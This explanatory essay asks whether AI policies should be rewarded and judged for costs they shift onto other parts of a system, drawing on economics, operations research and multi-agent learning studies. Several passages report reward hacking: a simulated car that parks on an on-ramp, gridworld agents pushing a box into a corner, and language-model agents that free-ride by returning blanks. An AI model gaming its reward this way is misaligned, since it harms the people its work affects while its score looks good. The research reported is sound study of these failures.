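# Should an AI policy be rewarded and evaluated for the costs it moves onto other parts of a system?

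## How a policy can improve its own number at the system's expense

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that determines what a system does based on what it observes. A thermostat follows a very simple policy written by a person. A program that routes delivery vans may follow a complicated one that it learned from experience, usually through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the policy acts, a scoring program turns the outcome into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. People evaluate the policy separately, measuring how well it does and deciding whether to keep it.

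Most policies work inside a larger system. The van-routing policy shares a company with a warehouse, which is a subsystem, a part of a larger system with its own function and measure of success. Suppose the routing policy is rewarded only for deliveries per hour. Deliveries per hour is then the policy's own metric, the quantity on which people train or judge it without regard to other components. If the policy raises that number by sending every van to the loading dock at eight in the morning, and the warehouse has to pay overtime to cope, the overtime is a displaced cost, a loss that the policy's actions cause outside its own metric. Economists call this a negative externality.

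Whether the company comes out ahead depends on another number, the system objective (G), which is a single measure of how well the whole system does across all the parts that somebody has decided to count. The system boundary separates the parties whose gains and losses enter G from everyone else. The company's boundary includes the overtime but probably not the commuters stuck behind the eight o'clock vans. Where the boundary should go is a separate dispute.

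### An example in numbers

Suppose policy A chooses a load x, say in thousands of queries per second, and sends it to subsystem B, a shared database. A's own metric is 10x − x², because more queries help at first and then start to interfere with each other. Each unit of load lowers B's performance by 4, in the same units as A's metric. If the system consists only of A and B, the metric for the whole system is G = 10x − x² − 4x = 6x − x².

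| Load x | A's own metric | Cost to B | System objective G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Training A on its own metric pushes x to 5, where 10 − 2x = 0 and extra load no longer raises A's score. A then scores 25, B loses 20, and the system nets 5. G peaks at x = 3, where 6 − 2x = 0. At that load, A scores 21, B loses 12, and the system nets 9.

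Even at the load that maximizes A's own score, the system nets 5, compared with 0 when A is switched off. At the load that is best for the system, B still bears a displaced cost of 12. Most of the waste comes from the last few increases in load. Going from 4.9 to 5 gains A only 0.01, while B loses 0.4. Near the top of any smooth curve, the policy gains almost nothing from a further increase, while the rest of the system still bears the full added cost.

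Policies trained in simulation have learned to do this without being told to. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies to drive some of the cars in a simulator where an on-ramp joins a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded average velocity as a proxy. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop their car on the ramp and never merge. This raised average velocity, because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging cars, but it made average commute time much worse. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which uses a similar merging task, describes how the stopped car blocks the ramp and the commute times of the cars behind it grow without limit.

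That reward covered every car, so the problem was that it measured the wrong thing, not that it left anyone out. Pan and colleagues also tested a reward that did leave cars out, because it monitored velocity only near the merge. They compare it to a city that measures speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. This reward also led to worse results on the true objective, with a sudden change in behaviour as the networks grew. But four of the nine flawed rewards that they tried across four environments did not lower the true reward.

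### What to train on and what to judge on

People often treat what to train a policy on and what to judge it on as a single decision. Pan and colleagues deliberately separated the two. They trained on the flawed reward and evaluated on the true one, which is how they discovered the problem with the parked car.

Policy A shows why the separation matters. If its engineers train and judge it on its own metric, it scores 25 out of a possible 25 and the fault is hidden. If they train it on its own metric but judge it on G, they can see the fault, because it scores 5 out of a possible 9. However, A will keep choosing x = 5 until somebody changes its reward or restricts its choices. If they train and judge it on G, it chooses x = 3 and scores the full 9.

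Training on G is not enough if the team still uses only A's own metric to decide which version to keep. An engineer comparing the new version with the old one would see that metric fall from 25 to 21, a 16% regression, even though the system's score rose from 5 to 9. A team with a firm rule against shipping regressions would then roll back the better policy.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this separation into a set of small test environments. Each one has a reward function, which the agent (the program that carries out the policy) observes, and a performance function, which is hidden from the agent and captures what the designers want. The researchers call a task a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are identical.

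In one of the specification problems, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. A hidden performance function subtracts a further 5 if the box ends up next to a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nobody can push it back. A longer path avoids this. Across the suite, two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden functions of the specification problems. Leike and colleagues expected this because neither algorithm had any mechanism for the hidden part, and they acknowledge that such a test can seem unfair to the agent.

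The gap also appears in newer agents built on language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports their results on the same suite. On the box task, they averaged 32.32 on the observed reward and 22.82 on the hidden one. If the penalties haven't changed, a gap of 9.5 suggests that the agents left the box in a corner nearly every time.

### Where the idea comes from

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou separated an investment's private net product, which is what the investor gets from it, from its social net product, which is what society as a whole gets. He was building on Alfred Marshall's idea of "external economies", as Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure I* recounts. Investors go by the private figure, so where the two differ, self-interest no longer directs resources to where they do the most good overall.

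A person who sells a service to another may also harm third parties who cannot collect compensation. Pigou called these harms "uncharged disservices". His examples include a landowner whose game-keeping causes rabbits to overrun a neighbour's land, and factory smoke, which damages buildings and vegetables in the rest of the town and makes residents pay for laundry and extra artificial light.

Operations research, the use of scientific method to choose among ways of reaching a goal, met the same problem inside organisations. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts tended to adopt the first plausible measure of success, and warned that calculating with the wrong measure amounts to answering the wrong question. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, defined sub-optimization as choosing among a relatively narrow set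 of options at a level below the top of the organisation. Large firms cannot avoid this, because top management cannot make every decision, but a department can become more efficient by its own measure while the firm makes less money.

McKean's running example is a delivery department looking for the cheapest way to get parts to customers within 48 hours. If it compares only its own costs, it may choose trucks, which may leave another department shipping its goods in less than full carloads. Trucks could also help another department, because the firm could paint advertisements on their sides and the gain would appear in that department's figures. McKean credits Hitch with observing that this resembles the gap economists describe between private and social costs. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation*, in the same journal, quotes Hitch as saying that economic theory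 was the only discipline he knew to have explored how lower-level and higher-level sub-optimization relate.

McKean advised departments to adopt whatever test top executives would use if they had to decide the matter themselves. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, since he admitted that even the executives could not trace a choice of delivery system all the way to its effect on profits.

Machine learning researchers met this problem when they began to run many learning programs side by side. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked what reward each learner should get so that the system as a whole does well. They called the measure for the whole system the world utility and the measure for one learner its private utility. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* notes that even when world utility is exactly the sum of the private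 utilities, learners that each greedily raise their own can drive the sum to its minimum.

Wolpert and Tumer also saw a large difference from economics, where a regulator has to use taxes and penalties to influence people who already have their own wants. The designer of a learning system chooses its goals. They concluded that such a designer does not need auctions or the other devices economists use to get people to answer honestly. This holds only for what the designer controls, which does not include the users or the neighbours.

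Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, apply Pigou's gap to digital services by separating the provider's utility from social utility. They argue that even a well-meaning provider may know what its users need but nothing about anyone else, so a service can be fair to every user and still harm non-users. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, add that an organisation's objective can also leave out people inside it. In their example, a company assigns time slots at the water cooler. Waiting times fall, but employees have fewer informal conversations there, and the company loses collaboration that it never thought to measure.

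### What is not a displaced cost

A policy causes many changes that nobody minds. A's queries make B's log files longer, but if storage is free and no one reads the logs, no one has lost anything. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes how an agent whose objective covers only one task is indifferent to the rest of its surroundings, so a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. But the paper treats avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding negative externalities, which is what people care about, so there is no reason to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

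A loss to one party can also leave the system as a whole no worse off. Pigou rejected as a fallacy the argument that a firm with a better machine should have to count the fall in value of its rivals' old machines. By that argument, railways would have had to compensate canals. The old producers lose when prices drop, but their customers gain at least as much, so counting only the losses overstates the harm to the system.

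A poorly trained version of A that settles on x = 2 scores 16 out of a possible 25 on its own metric. The system then nets 8, compared with 5 under a competent A. Training A better on its own metric would therefore make the overall result worse, much as larger networks did on the on-ramp.

A policy can also score well while failing at its task. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its own vision. The floor stays dirty, and the loss falls on the people who wanted it clean. Amodei and colleagues call this reward hacking and list it separately from side effects. Pan and colleagues use the same term for both, so a reader cannot tell from the term alone whether a third party was harmed.

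### Four views and four questions

There are four competing views on how to handle displaced costs. The first is that each policy should keep its own metric, and whoever designs the system around it should handle the trade-offs. The second is that every policy should receive the same reward, G. The third is that each policy should be penalized for the losses it causes elsewhere, as with a tax, or given a difference reward, which is G minus what G would have been without that policy. The fourth is that each policy should keep its own metric, but with a cap on the harm it may do. Harm here is the fraction by which another party's performance falls, against a stated baseline, when the policy is present.

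These views differ on four questions. Can anyone measure displaced costs well enough to include them in a reward or a test? How large are they in systems people actually use? Whose costs count, and how much? Does counting effects on others give a policy a reason to manipulate them, for instance by changing what they want so that they are easier to satisfy?

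## The case for keeping each policy's own metric

Keeping each policy's own metric gives the policy a clear training signal. When engineers reward the van-routing policy for deliveries per hour, the reward depends mostly on what the vans do. If the reward also counted warehouse overtime, a flu outbreak among the loaders would lower the reward even on days when the routing was excellent. The learning algorithm would then need many more days of data to distinguish the effects of bad routes from those of unrelated events.

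Separate measures also help engineers find faults. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a tax program with one part that adds up income, another that works out deductions and a third that writes the return. Each part has a specification that defines the correct output for any input. If the deductions are wrong because the income figure was wrong, the deductions part still handled its input correctly, so an engineer knows to repair the income part. Repairing a part never makes the program as a whole less correct, although it may expose a bug somewhere else. Separate teams can therefore improve or replace parts without understanding the rest.

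Another argument is that each team can fix only its own part of the system. The routing team can change routes, but it can't hire loaders. On this view, a team should answer for its own component, and whoever designs the system should handle trade-offs between components.

### Direct and social alignment

A similar division of labour appears in arguments about AI and society. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of any costs it imposes on others. They call it socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

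Direct alignment is largely a technical problem. Operators have to work out what they want, convey it to the system and get the system to act on it. Social alignment adds a conflict of interest, because an operator may be content with a system that hurts somebody else. Better engineering won't remove that conflict, so Korinek and Balwit look to the institutions that already restrain people and firms, including informal norms, prohibitions, lawsuits and taxes. They prefer a tax to a ban when an activity is worth having in smaller amounts, and the revenue can go to the people the activity harms.

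A designer who wants to write society's welfare into a reward function also needs a complete ranking of outcomes, which society doesn't have. Condorcet observed in 1785 that majority votes can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method of combining preferences avoids this problem, except letting one person decide everything. People agree on many important choices, and Korinek and Balwit call a system socially aligned if it respects that agreement. They warn that an altruist who acts on a mistaken idea of what society wants becomes a dictator.

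Some losses to outsiders are also acceptable. When a company improves its AI system and takes customers from a rival, the rival bears a large cost, but society allows this as long as consumers benefit and the company obeys the law. A policy that had to avoid every such loss could not compete.

However, this argument covers less than it may seem to. In Korinek and Balwit's example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximize engagement on a social network, and political polarization rises. This is a failure of social alignment if he finds out and carries on, but a failure of direct alignment if he is dismayed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. The van company is like the dismayed Mark. It runs both the vans and the warehouse and pays the overtime itself, so the routing policy is failing its own operator. Laws and taxes might protect the commuters, but they won't fix this problem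 at the loading dock.

Korinek and Balwit argue that rules for operators are enough to address harm to outsiders only if the operator obeys them and the system does what the operator wants. Otherwise, they favour norms that apply directly to AI systems, such as a requirement that a lending algorithm be unbiased. Regulators can check an algorithm for bias more easily than they could check the individual decisions of loan officers.

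### Isolation and fixed rules for conflicts

When one organization controls a system, its engineers can do some of this work with interfaces, fixed points where components may affect each other under set rules. Telephone companies found they needed interfaces when they added call forwarding and call waiting. Developers had built the two features separately, and an incoming call on a busy line triggered both. Software engineers call this a feature interaction, which is unexpected behaviour that appears when separately developed components run together.

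The number of potential interactions grows exponentially with the number of components, so nobody can check them all in advance. Kästner and colleagues recommend preparing for interactions that no one has foreseen. One way is to isolate components. Android keeps apps largely separate: they cannot read each other's files or internal state, and they communicate through channels that the operating system controls. Another way is to set a default rule for settling conflicts. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, emergency braking and map may each propose a different speed, and the designers can have the car always take the lowest. The braking team doesn't need to know how the cruise-control team measures success, and either team can rebuild its component as long as it still proposes a speed.

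The rule works because the proposals are all speeds and the lowest is usually the safest. Kästner and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to transfer to other domains. Full isolation is rarely desirable because components usually need to work together. Some interactions also bypass the software. In an automated home, the heater's warm air may pass through the ceiling fan and out of a window that a third device has opened.

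Learned components have no specification like the tax program's, so their faults are much harder to trace. Kästner and colleagues take an example from Nushi and colleagues (2017), who studied a program that captions images in three stages. A detector lists objects in the image with confidence scores, a language model writes 500 plausible sentences from those words, and a ranker picks the sentence that best fits the image. One picture got the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although it contained no blender. The detector had listed a blender with low confidence, the language model rated a sitting blender as fairly plausible, and the ranker chose that sentence. Each stage contributed to the mistake, and it is hard to say which one a team should fix first.

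In another case, the program's caption described a teddy bear on top of a computer that wasn't in the image. Correcting the detector's output by hand made the detector perfect on that image by its own measure, but the system as a whole did worse. Its new caption added a person wearing glasses and holding the bear.

The two captions show that, in a system with learned components, improving one part can harm the whole, but they don't show how often this happens. Kästner and colleagues think that imperfect decompositions usually work, but they conclude that teams must also test the assembled system against its overall goals. By that standard, a team can still train each policy on its own metric but shouldn't judge it on that metric alone.

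### How two parts of Linux work against each other

Operating systems are a good test of this view because their many components share one machine but serve separate goals. *nuKSM* (Panda, Panwar and Basu) describes a conflict between two memory-management components of Linux.

Large servers often have two or more processors in separate sockets, each with its own memory. A processor can read memory attached to another socket, but this is slower. On the test server, a read from another socket took 139 nanoseconds instead of 89. Engineers call this arrangement non-uniform memory access, or NUMA. A Linux component called AutoNUMA tries to reduce the delay by moving pages, which are fixed-size blocks of memory, closer to the processors that use them most.

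Another component, Kernel Same-page Merging (KSM), saves memory. It looks for pages with identical contents, keeps one copy and frees the others. Duplicates are common when a server hosts several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that often run the same software. The conflict arises as follows:

1. Two virtual machines, VM-0 and VM-1, run on different sockets. Each has its own nearby copy of many identical pages, so both can read them quickly.
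2. KSM scans one machine's memory at a time. On its first pass, it computes a checksum for each page, a short number that lets it detect later changes.
3. On the second pass, suppose it reaches VM-1 first. Pages that haven't changed become candidates for merging.
4. It then scans VM-0 and finds pages that match the candidates. Its rule is to keep the page it is scanning and free the candidate, so VM-0's copies survive and VM-1's disappear.
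5. VM-1 now has to read all of those pages from the other socket.
6. AutoNUMA leaves them where they are, because it does not move merged pages.

AutoNUMA's rule makes sense for a page that both sockets use, since moving it closer to one processor takes it further from the other. KSM's rule is harmless if the only goal is to save memory, because keeping either copy saves the same amount. Together, however, the two rules can put the whole slowdown on one virtual machine, and which one depends on the order in which the virtual machines started.

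Panda and colleagues ran identical programs in both virtual machines. With KSM off, the two performed similarly. With KSM on, their performance differed by 16% to 46%, depending on the program. A program that looks up random entries in a large array ran 46% slower in VM-1 and no slower in VM-0. In another test, VM-1's throughput fell by more than 15% even though it had the highest priority Linux allows and VM-0 had the lowest. Measuring only the memory KSM saved would not have revealed these effects.

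KSM and AutoNUMA are hand-written and do not learn, so their conflict comes from how the system divides its goals, not from a fault specific to machine learning. A learned replacement for KSM could cause the same conflict if it were rewarded only for saving memory.

Linux offers isolation as a remedy. Red Hat's *NUMA-Aware Kernel SamePage Merging (KSM)* describes a setting that restricts merging to pages on the same NUMA node, which here means the same socket. The setting prevents the problem but gives up the memory that merging across sockets would save. Linux merges across all nodes by default.

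Panda and colleagues instead changed KSM's rule for choosing which copy to keep. Their version, nuKSM, uses Linux's existing lists of pages in active use. If only one copy is active, nuKSM keeps it. If both are active, it alternates between sockets. To measure fairness, they divided the smaller of the two programs' slowdowns by the larger, so 1 means both slowed down equally.

| Program | Fairness, KSM | Fairness, nuKSM | Memory saved, KSM (GiB) | Memory saved, nuKSM (GiB) | Combined running time, nuKSM ÷ KSM |
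|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSBench | 0.84 | 0.98 | 10.76 | 10.79 | 0.99 |
| BTree | 0.85 | 0.98 | 5.18 | 5.29 | 0.99 |
| MySQL | 0.85 | 0.99 | 15.90 | 15.97 | 1.00 |
| CG | 0.77 | 0.99 | 2.40 | 2.39 | 0.99 |
| RandomAccess | 0.70 | 0.94 | 3.14 | 3.16 | 0.99 |

nuKSM hardly changed KSM's own metric or the combined running time, but it spread the slowdown much more evenly between the two virtual machines. CG, for example, had run 31% slower in VM-1 and at full speed in VM-0, or about 15% more time in total, and nuKSM mostly divided that loss between the two. nuKSM therefore barely improved G if G is total running time, but improved it a lot if G also includes fairness or respect for priorities.

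### When one policy's results are another's inputs

Components can also affect each other without competing over the same pages. Saxena, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On a Foundation Model for Operating Systems*, give the example of a scheduler and a cache. The scheduler decides which process runs next, and it does this better if it knows how long each one will take. The cache policy decides which data to keep in a small, fast memory. This affects how long processes take, and so which one the scheduler should run next. A scheduler that learned its timings under one cache policy may make poor choices after a team installs another, even if the new cache policy is better by its own measure.

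Saxena and colleagues warn that fine-tuning such components separately could limit the operating system's overall performance and break system-wide guarantees, such as that no process waits forever. They suggest training the components jointly, with formal guarantees that their actions will combine safely. Their paper is a research agenda, so it does not measure how much performance is lost by training them separately.

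The concern also applies outside operating systems. Tschand, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI for Systems*, surveyed more than 275 papers on generative AI in computing, from software to chip design. They found that gains spanning several layers of a system require control across those layers, but feedback is usually local. In chip design, for instance, an early decision about where to put the major blocks limits how the wires can run, which determines whether signals arrive on time.

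### Sharing information but not rewards

The Learning-Directed Operating System project (LDOS), run by researchers at four American universities, aims to build an operating system around learned policies. In *LDOS*, an article for SIGOPS, a professional group of operating-systems researchers, the team says a basic flaw of current systems is that their policies were never designed to work together, and gives KSM and AutoNUMA as its example. It proposes training policies on shared representations, which are learned summaries of the system's state that several policies can use, and cites a system called UNUM as an early success.

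*UNUM* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, USENIX NSDI networking conference, 2026) applied the idea to Orca, a controller that decides how fast to send data over a network, and Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streaming video. UNUM gives both controllers a summary of recent network conditions. A neural network produces this summary from six statistics, including delay, throughput and packet loss, measured over the last ten round trips between sender and receiver. The researchers trained the neural network to predict how those statistics would change next. They collected more than 35 million samples and used 80% of them for training. The samples covered file transfers and video streams under many sending algorithms, so they reflect how such controllers affect one another.

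They then retrained Orca with the summary as an extra input. Retraining Pensieve would have taken months, so they added a small network that adjusts its decisions. Orca's average test reward rose by 13.64%, and by 19.65% with a guardrail that falls back to the original Orca when predictions go wrong. Pensieve's rose by 45.48%.

A policy may be able to get these gains without a shared representation. Chen and colleagues also gave Pensieve's added network the raw statistics instead of the summary. With the same total number of parameters, this version did far worse than the original Pensieve. With four times as many, it improved on the original by 62.43%, compared with 40.84% for the UNUM version. The shared summary supplies the information with fewer parameters, but a larger network can apparently extract it from the raw statistics.

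Both controllers kept their original rewards. Orca's reward rises with throughput and falls with delay and packet loss, while Pensieve's rises with video quality and falls with stalls and sudden changes in quality. Because the researchers tested the controllers separately, the results show that each got better at its own job, but not whether the two work better together. Orca used more of the available capacity, but its queues were slightly longer on average, and on a shared link that delays other people's traffic too.

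Better information can still reduce the costs a policy moves onto others when those costs come from mistakes. Chen and colleagues also gave UNUM's predictions to BBR, a hand-written algorithm designed to match its sending rate to the network's capacity. Its average queueing delay fell from 67.5 to 52.2 milliseconds, while its use of the link rose to 98.6%. BBR had been filling queues because its estimates were inaccurate, so better estimates helped it and would probably help anyone sharing the link. Information can also help divide delay more fairly. KSM saves the same amount of memory whichever copy it keeps, so Panda and colleagues could use information about page use to spread the delay more evenly between the virtual machines without reducing KSM's memory savings, although the total delay hardly fell.

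Information about a displaced cost is not enough to change a policy's choice when the policy gains from displacing it. Policy A in the earlier example could be given the exact cost of each query to the database and would still choose a load of 5, because its own metric peaks there. More information might even help it find that peak faster. Joint training of the kind Saxena and colleagues suggest could change A's choice, but somebody would first have to decide what the components should achieve together, such as how much slower a virtual machine may run for each gigabyte of memory saved.

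## The case for one shared reward for the whole system

Once somebody has chosen a goal for the whole system, the most direct way to pursue it is to give every policy the same reward, G. Policy A would then send the database a load of 3 instead of 5. The van company would reward both its routing policy and its warehouse policy for total profit after overtime. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies several learning programs in one environment, call a setting cooperative when all the agents have the same goal. Huh and Mohapatra (2023) note in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that a shared reward is practical because defining a separate reward for each agent in a joint task can be hard even when defining one for the group is trivial.

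Each policy's reward is G, so if one policy changes while the others stay the same, its reward rises exactly when G rises. The policy therefore can't gain by moving a cost onto another part of the system that G counts. It can still gain by moving costs onto parties that G leaves out, such as the commuters behind the vans.

But a shared reward doesn't guarantee the best outcome. Suppose the vans and the warehouse can each work mornings or nights. The company makes 6 if both work mornings, 10 if both work nights, and 0 if they work at different times. Once both have settled on mornings, whichever tries nights alone lowers G from 6 to 0, so its learning algorithm pushes it back to mornings. Both working mornings is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome that no participant can improve by changing alone.

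The guarantee also assumes that the other policies stay fixed, but in training they usually all change at once. If two policies overload a database and each cuts its load by the full amount needed, G can fall, even though either cut alone would have raised it.

### Finding one policy's effect in everyone's results

The main objection to a shared reward is that it makes learning slow. Suppose the shared reward, G, is the sum of 100 policies' contributions, which vary independently from trial to trial, each with a variance of 1. One policy is choosing between two actions, and the better one would add 1 to G on average. Its learning algorithm tries each action in m trials and compares the average values of G.

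G has a variance of 100, so its average over m trials has a variance of 100/m, and the difference between the two actions' averages has a variance of 200/m. The standard error, the typical size of the error in that difference, is √(200/m). A common threshold for telling an effect from chance is two standard errors. The gain of 1 meets that threshold when 2√(200/m) = 1, which takes 800 trials of each action. If only the policy's own variance of 1 remained, the equation would be 2√(2/m) = 1, which takes 8 trials of each action.

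With N policies, the comparison takes 8N trials per action, or 800 for 100 policies. If each policy picks its actions at random, they can all learn from the same trials, so the total per action stays at 800 instead of growing to 80,000. That is still a hundred times the 8 trials needed without the noise from the other policies.

This calculation assumes that G is the sum of the contributions and that they vary independently. If all 100 rose and fell together, G would have a variance of 10,000 and the comparison would take 80,000 trials. If the contributions interact, the better action has no fixed value. For example, a faster route is worth little on a day when the warehouse is shut. A policy's own contribution is a safe substitute for G only if the policy's actions change nothing else, which isn't true of policy A.

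Learning algorithms that adjust a policy in small steps have the same problem. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) approximate the variance of each step for one of N agents as σ²(self) + (N − 1)σ²(others), where σ²(self) is the noise from the agent's own random choices and σ²(others) is the noise from each other agent's. Engineers therefore have to collect more data per step as N grows to keep the error constant. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) derives an upper bound on the variance that also grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The problem can be worse when the agents' contributions to the reward aren't additive. In an artificial game in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), the chance that a step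 goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

Removing the noise wouldn't solve the problem entirely. Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider n agents that each choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, with no randomness in the rewards. The learner sees only the average reward, which can take just n + 1 values, so a trial reveals little about n separate choices. They prove that, in the worst case, any such learner needs at least about 0.32n / ln(n + 1) trials to come close to the best policy.

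Bagnell and Ng say that learning would take on the order of 100,000 days in a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day. Their formula, including the logarithm, gives a minimum of only about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years.

They also show that the number of trials can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n if the learner sees each agent's local reward. This requires that each agent affect only a few neighbours and that the learner explore every local situation often enough. Their method uses the local rewards to estimate how the system works, then computes the policy that maximizes the total. The objective is still G, so engineers can keep a shared goal and still give the learning algorithm each agent's local reward.

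Yang and Liu also keep G as the objective, but add a second signal from an engineering model. In cloud computing, for example, queueing theory can predict what a well-balanced set of servers looks like. Their method nudges each policy towards that balance, using only the servers its actions affect, so the noise in this signal doesn't grow with N. They prove that the nudge doesn't change which policies learning can settle on, provided that moving towards the predicted balance always improves G. In their tests on cloud scheduling and power dispatch, training converged within 10 episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents. The method can only be used on systems that someone can model this well.

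### Lazy agents and the packet-routing comparison

A shared reward can also lead to free-riding, in which an agent contributes little but receives the same reward as the rest. Multi-agent researchers call these lazy agents. This can happen without any intent to shirk, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever an agent was doing when its teammates did well. A good action can also earn a low reward if the agent's teammates perform badly.

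*Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020) compared shared and local rewards in simulated computer networks. Routers learned to split traffic among several paths, and the goal was to minimize use of the network's busiest link. The shared, or "global", reward was 1 minus the fraction of that link's capacity in use. The "direct" local reward applied the same formula only to links attached to the router, and the "basin" local reward applied it to every link the router could send traffic onto.

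Mixed rewards added the global reward to a local one. Adaptive rewards did the same but gradually reduced the weight on the local part, so training ended close to the global reward. The researchers ran each version 10 times on each of three networks. The table gives the number of runs that converged, followed by the average use of the busiest link (lower is better).

| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
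|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 3; 0.767 | 3; 0.733 | 1; 0.800 |
| Direct local | 5; 0.800 | 4; 0.725 | 3; 0.750 |
| Basin local | 5; 0.740 | 5; 0.620 | 2; 0.700 |
| Global + direct | 6; 0.767 | 5; 0.640 | 5; 0.720 |
| Global + basin | 8; 0.750 | 9; 0.678 | 3; 0.733 |
| Adaptive, direct | 7; 0.700 | 7; 0.671 | 6; 0.733 |
| Adaptive, basin | 9; 0.729 | 9; 0.725 | 5; 0.650 |

The global reward converged least often on every network, even though it was the quantity the researchers wanted to improve. This may be partly because it depends on a single link, so a router that improves traffic anywhere else gets no credit until the busiest link changes.

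The direct local reward failed differently. In most of its failed runs on the simple network, the most or least heavily used link was one of two further downstream, which the nearest learning router's direct local reward didn't cover. A displaced cost would look like this here, and a shared reward is supposed to prevent it.

Combining the two kinds of reward usually helped, but the basin local reward alone gave the lowest link use on the moderate network. Ten runs are too few to conclude much from a difference between three and five successes, although a difference between three and nine is less likely to be chance. Mao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They recommend the mixed rewards for ordinary use because the adaptive ones needed careful tuning.

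Free-riding also appears in teams of language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists it among five recurring failures. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and another carries out the steps. Every turn receives the same credit for the final answer. After training, the second agent often returned blanks or copied the plan. To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's access to that agent's message and measured how much the next message changed. The second agent's influence was well below its level before training.

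The system's score on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6%. The shared reward may not have been the main cause of the agents' laziness, since ReMA's training formula also divided each update by the number of turns, which favoured short exchanges. Removing that division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it.

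### Avalon-M1

These problems have led many developers to avoid a plain shared reward for language-model teams. Kimi K2.5, for instance, trained only the agent that hands out the work and froze the rest, citing the difficulty of assigning credit. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) tried the plain shared reward. Earlier results from StarCraft, a strategy game, gave some reason to think it could work, since agents trained on the team reward alone had performed as well as agents trained with methods designed to assign credit.

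Avalon-M1-Mini is a language model with 120 billion parameters. It runs as an organisation with a "CEO" agent that can hire up to eight specialists. They share files and a message board, and any agent can read another's full working record. All nine use the same model weights and differ only in their instructions and what they have seen so far. Training worked as follows:

1. The model attempted the same task 16 times. In 80% of attempts, the CEO could hire specialists.
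2. The researchers added up all the rewards that an organisation earned before it finished or ran out of time. The time limit rose from two hours to just over five during training.
3. They compared each total with the others in its group.
4. Every piece of text that any agent in the organisation had written received the same credit or blame, with no estimate of who had helped.

Besides rewarding task results, the researchers subtracted reward for malformed tool calls and for calls that returned errors. They also penalized an organisation for each specialist it could have hired but didn't, to force the model to learn to work in a team. The growth of teams in training therefore isn't evidence that the task reward alone favoured them. Rewarding the use of more agents also carries a risk, since a bonus for parallel work can produce sub-agents that do nothing useful.

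The time limit also mattered because a shared reward gives no credit for finishing sooner. When time is limited, a team that divides the work well can earn more.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. Specialists planned or offered to help a teammate in about 10% of team runs at the start and nearly 60% towards the end. Zarov and colleagues didn't measure free-riding directly, but these changes are some evidence against it.

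After training, they compared an organisation of up to eight hires with three other ways of running the same model. The first was an ordinary single agent. The second was a single agent that had to keep working until it had written as much as the organisation. In the third, eight agents worked separately and the model then picked one of their answers.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Organisation | Single agent, equal output | Eight separate agents |
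|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (maths proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (software) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

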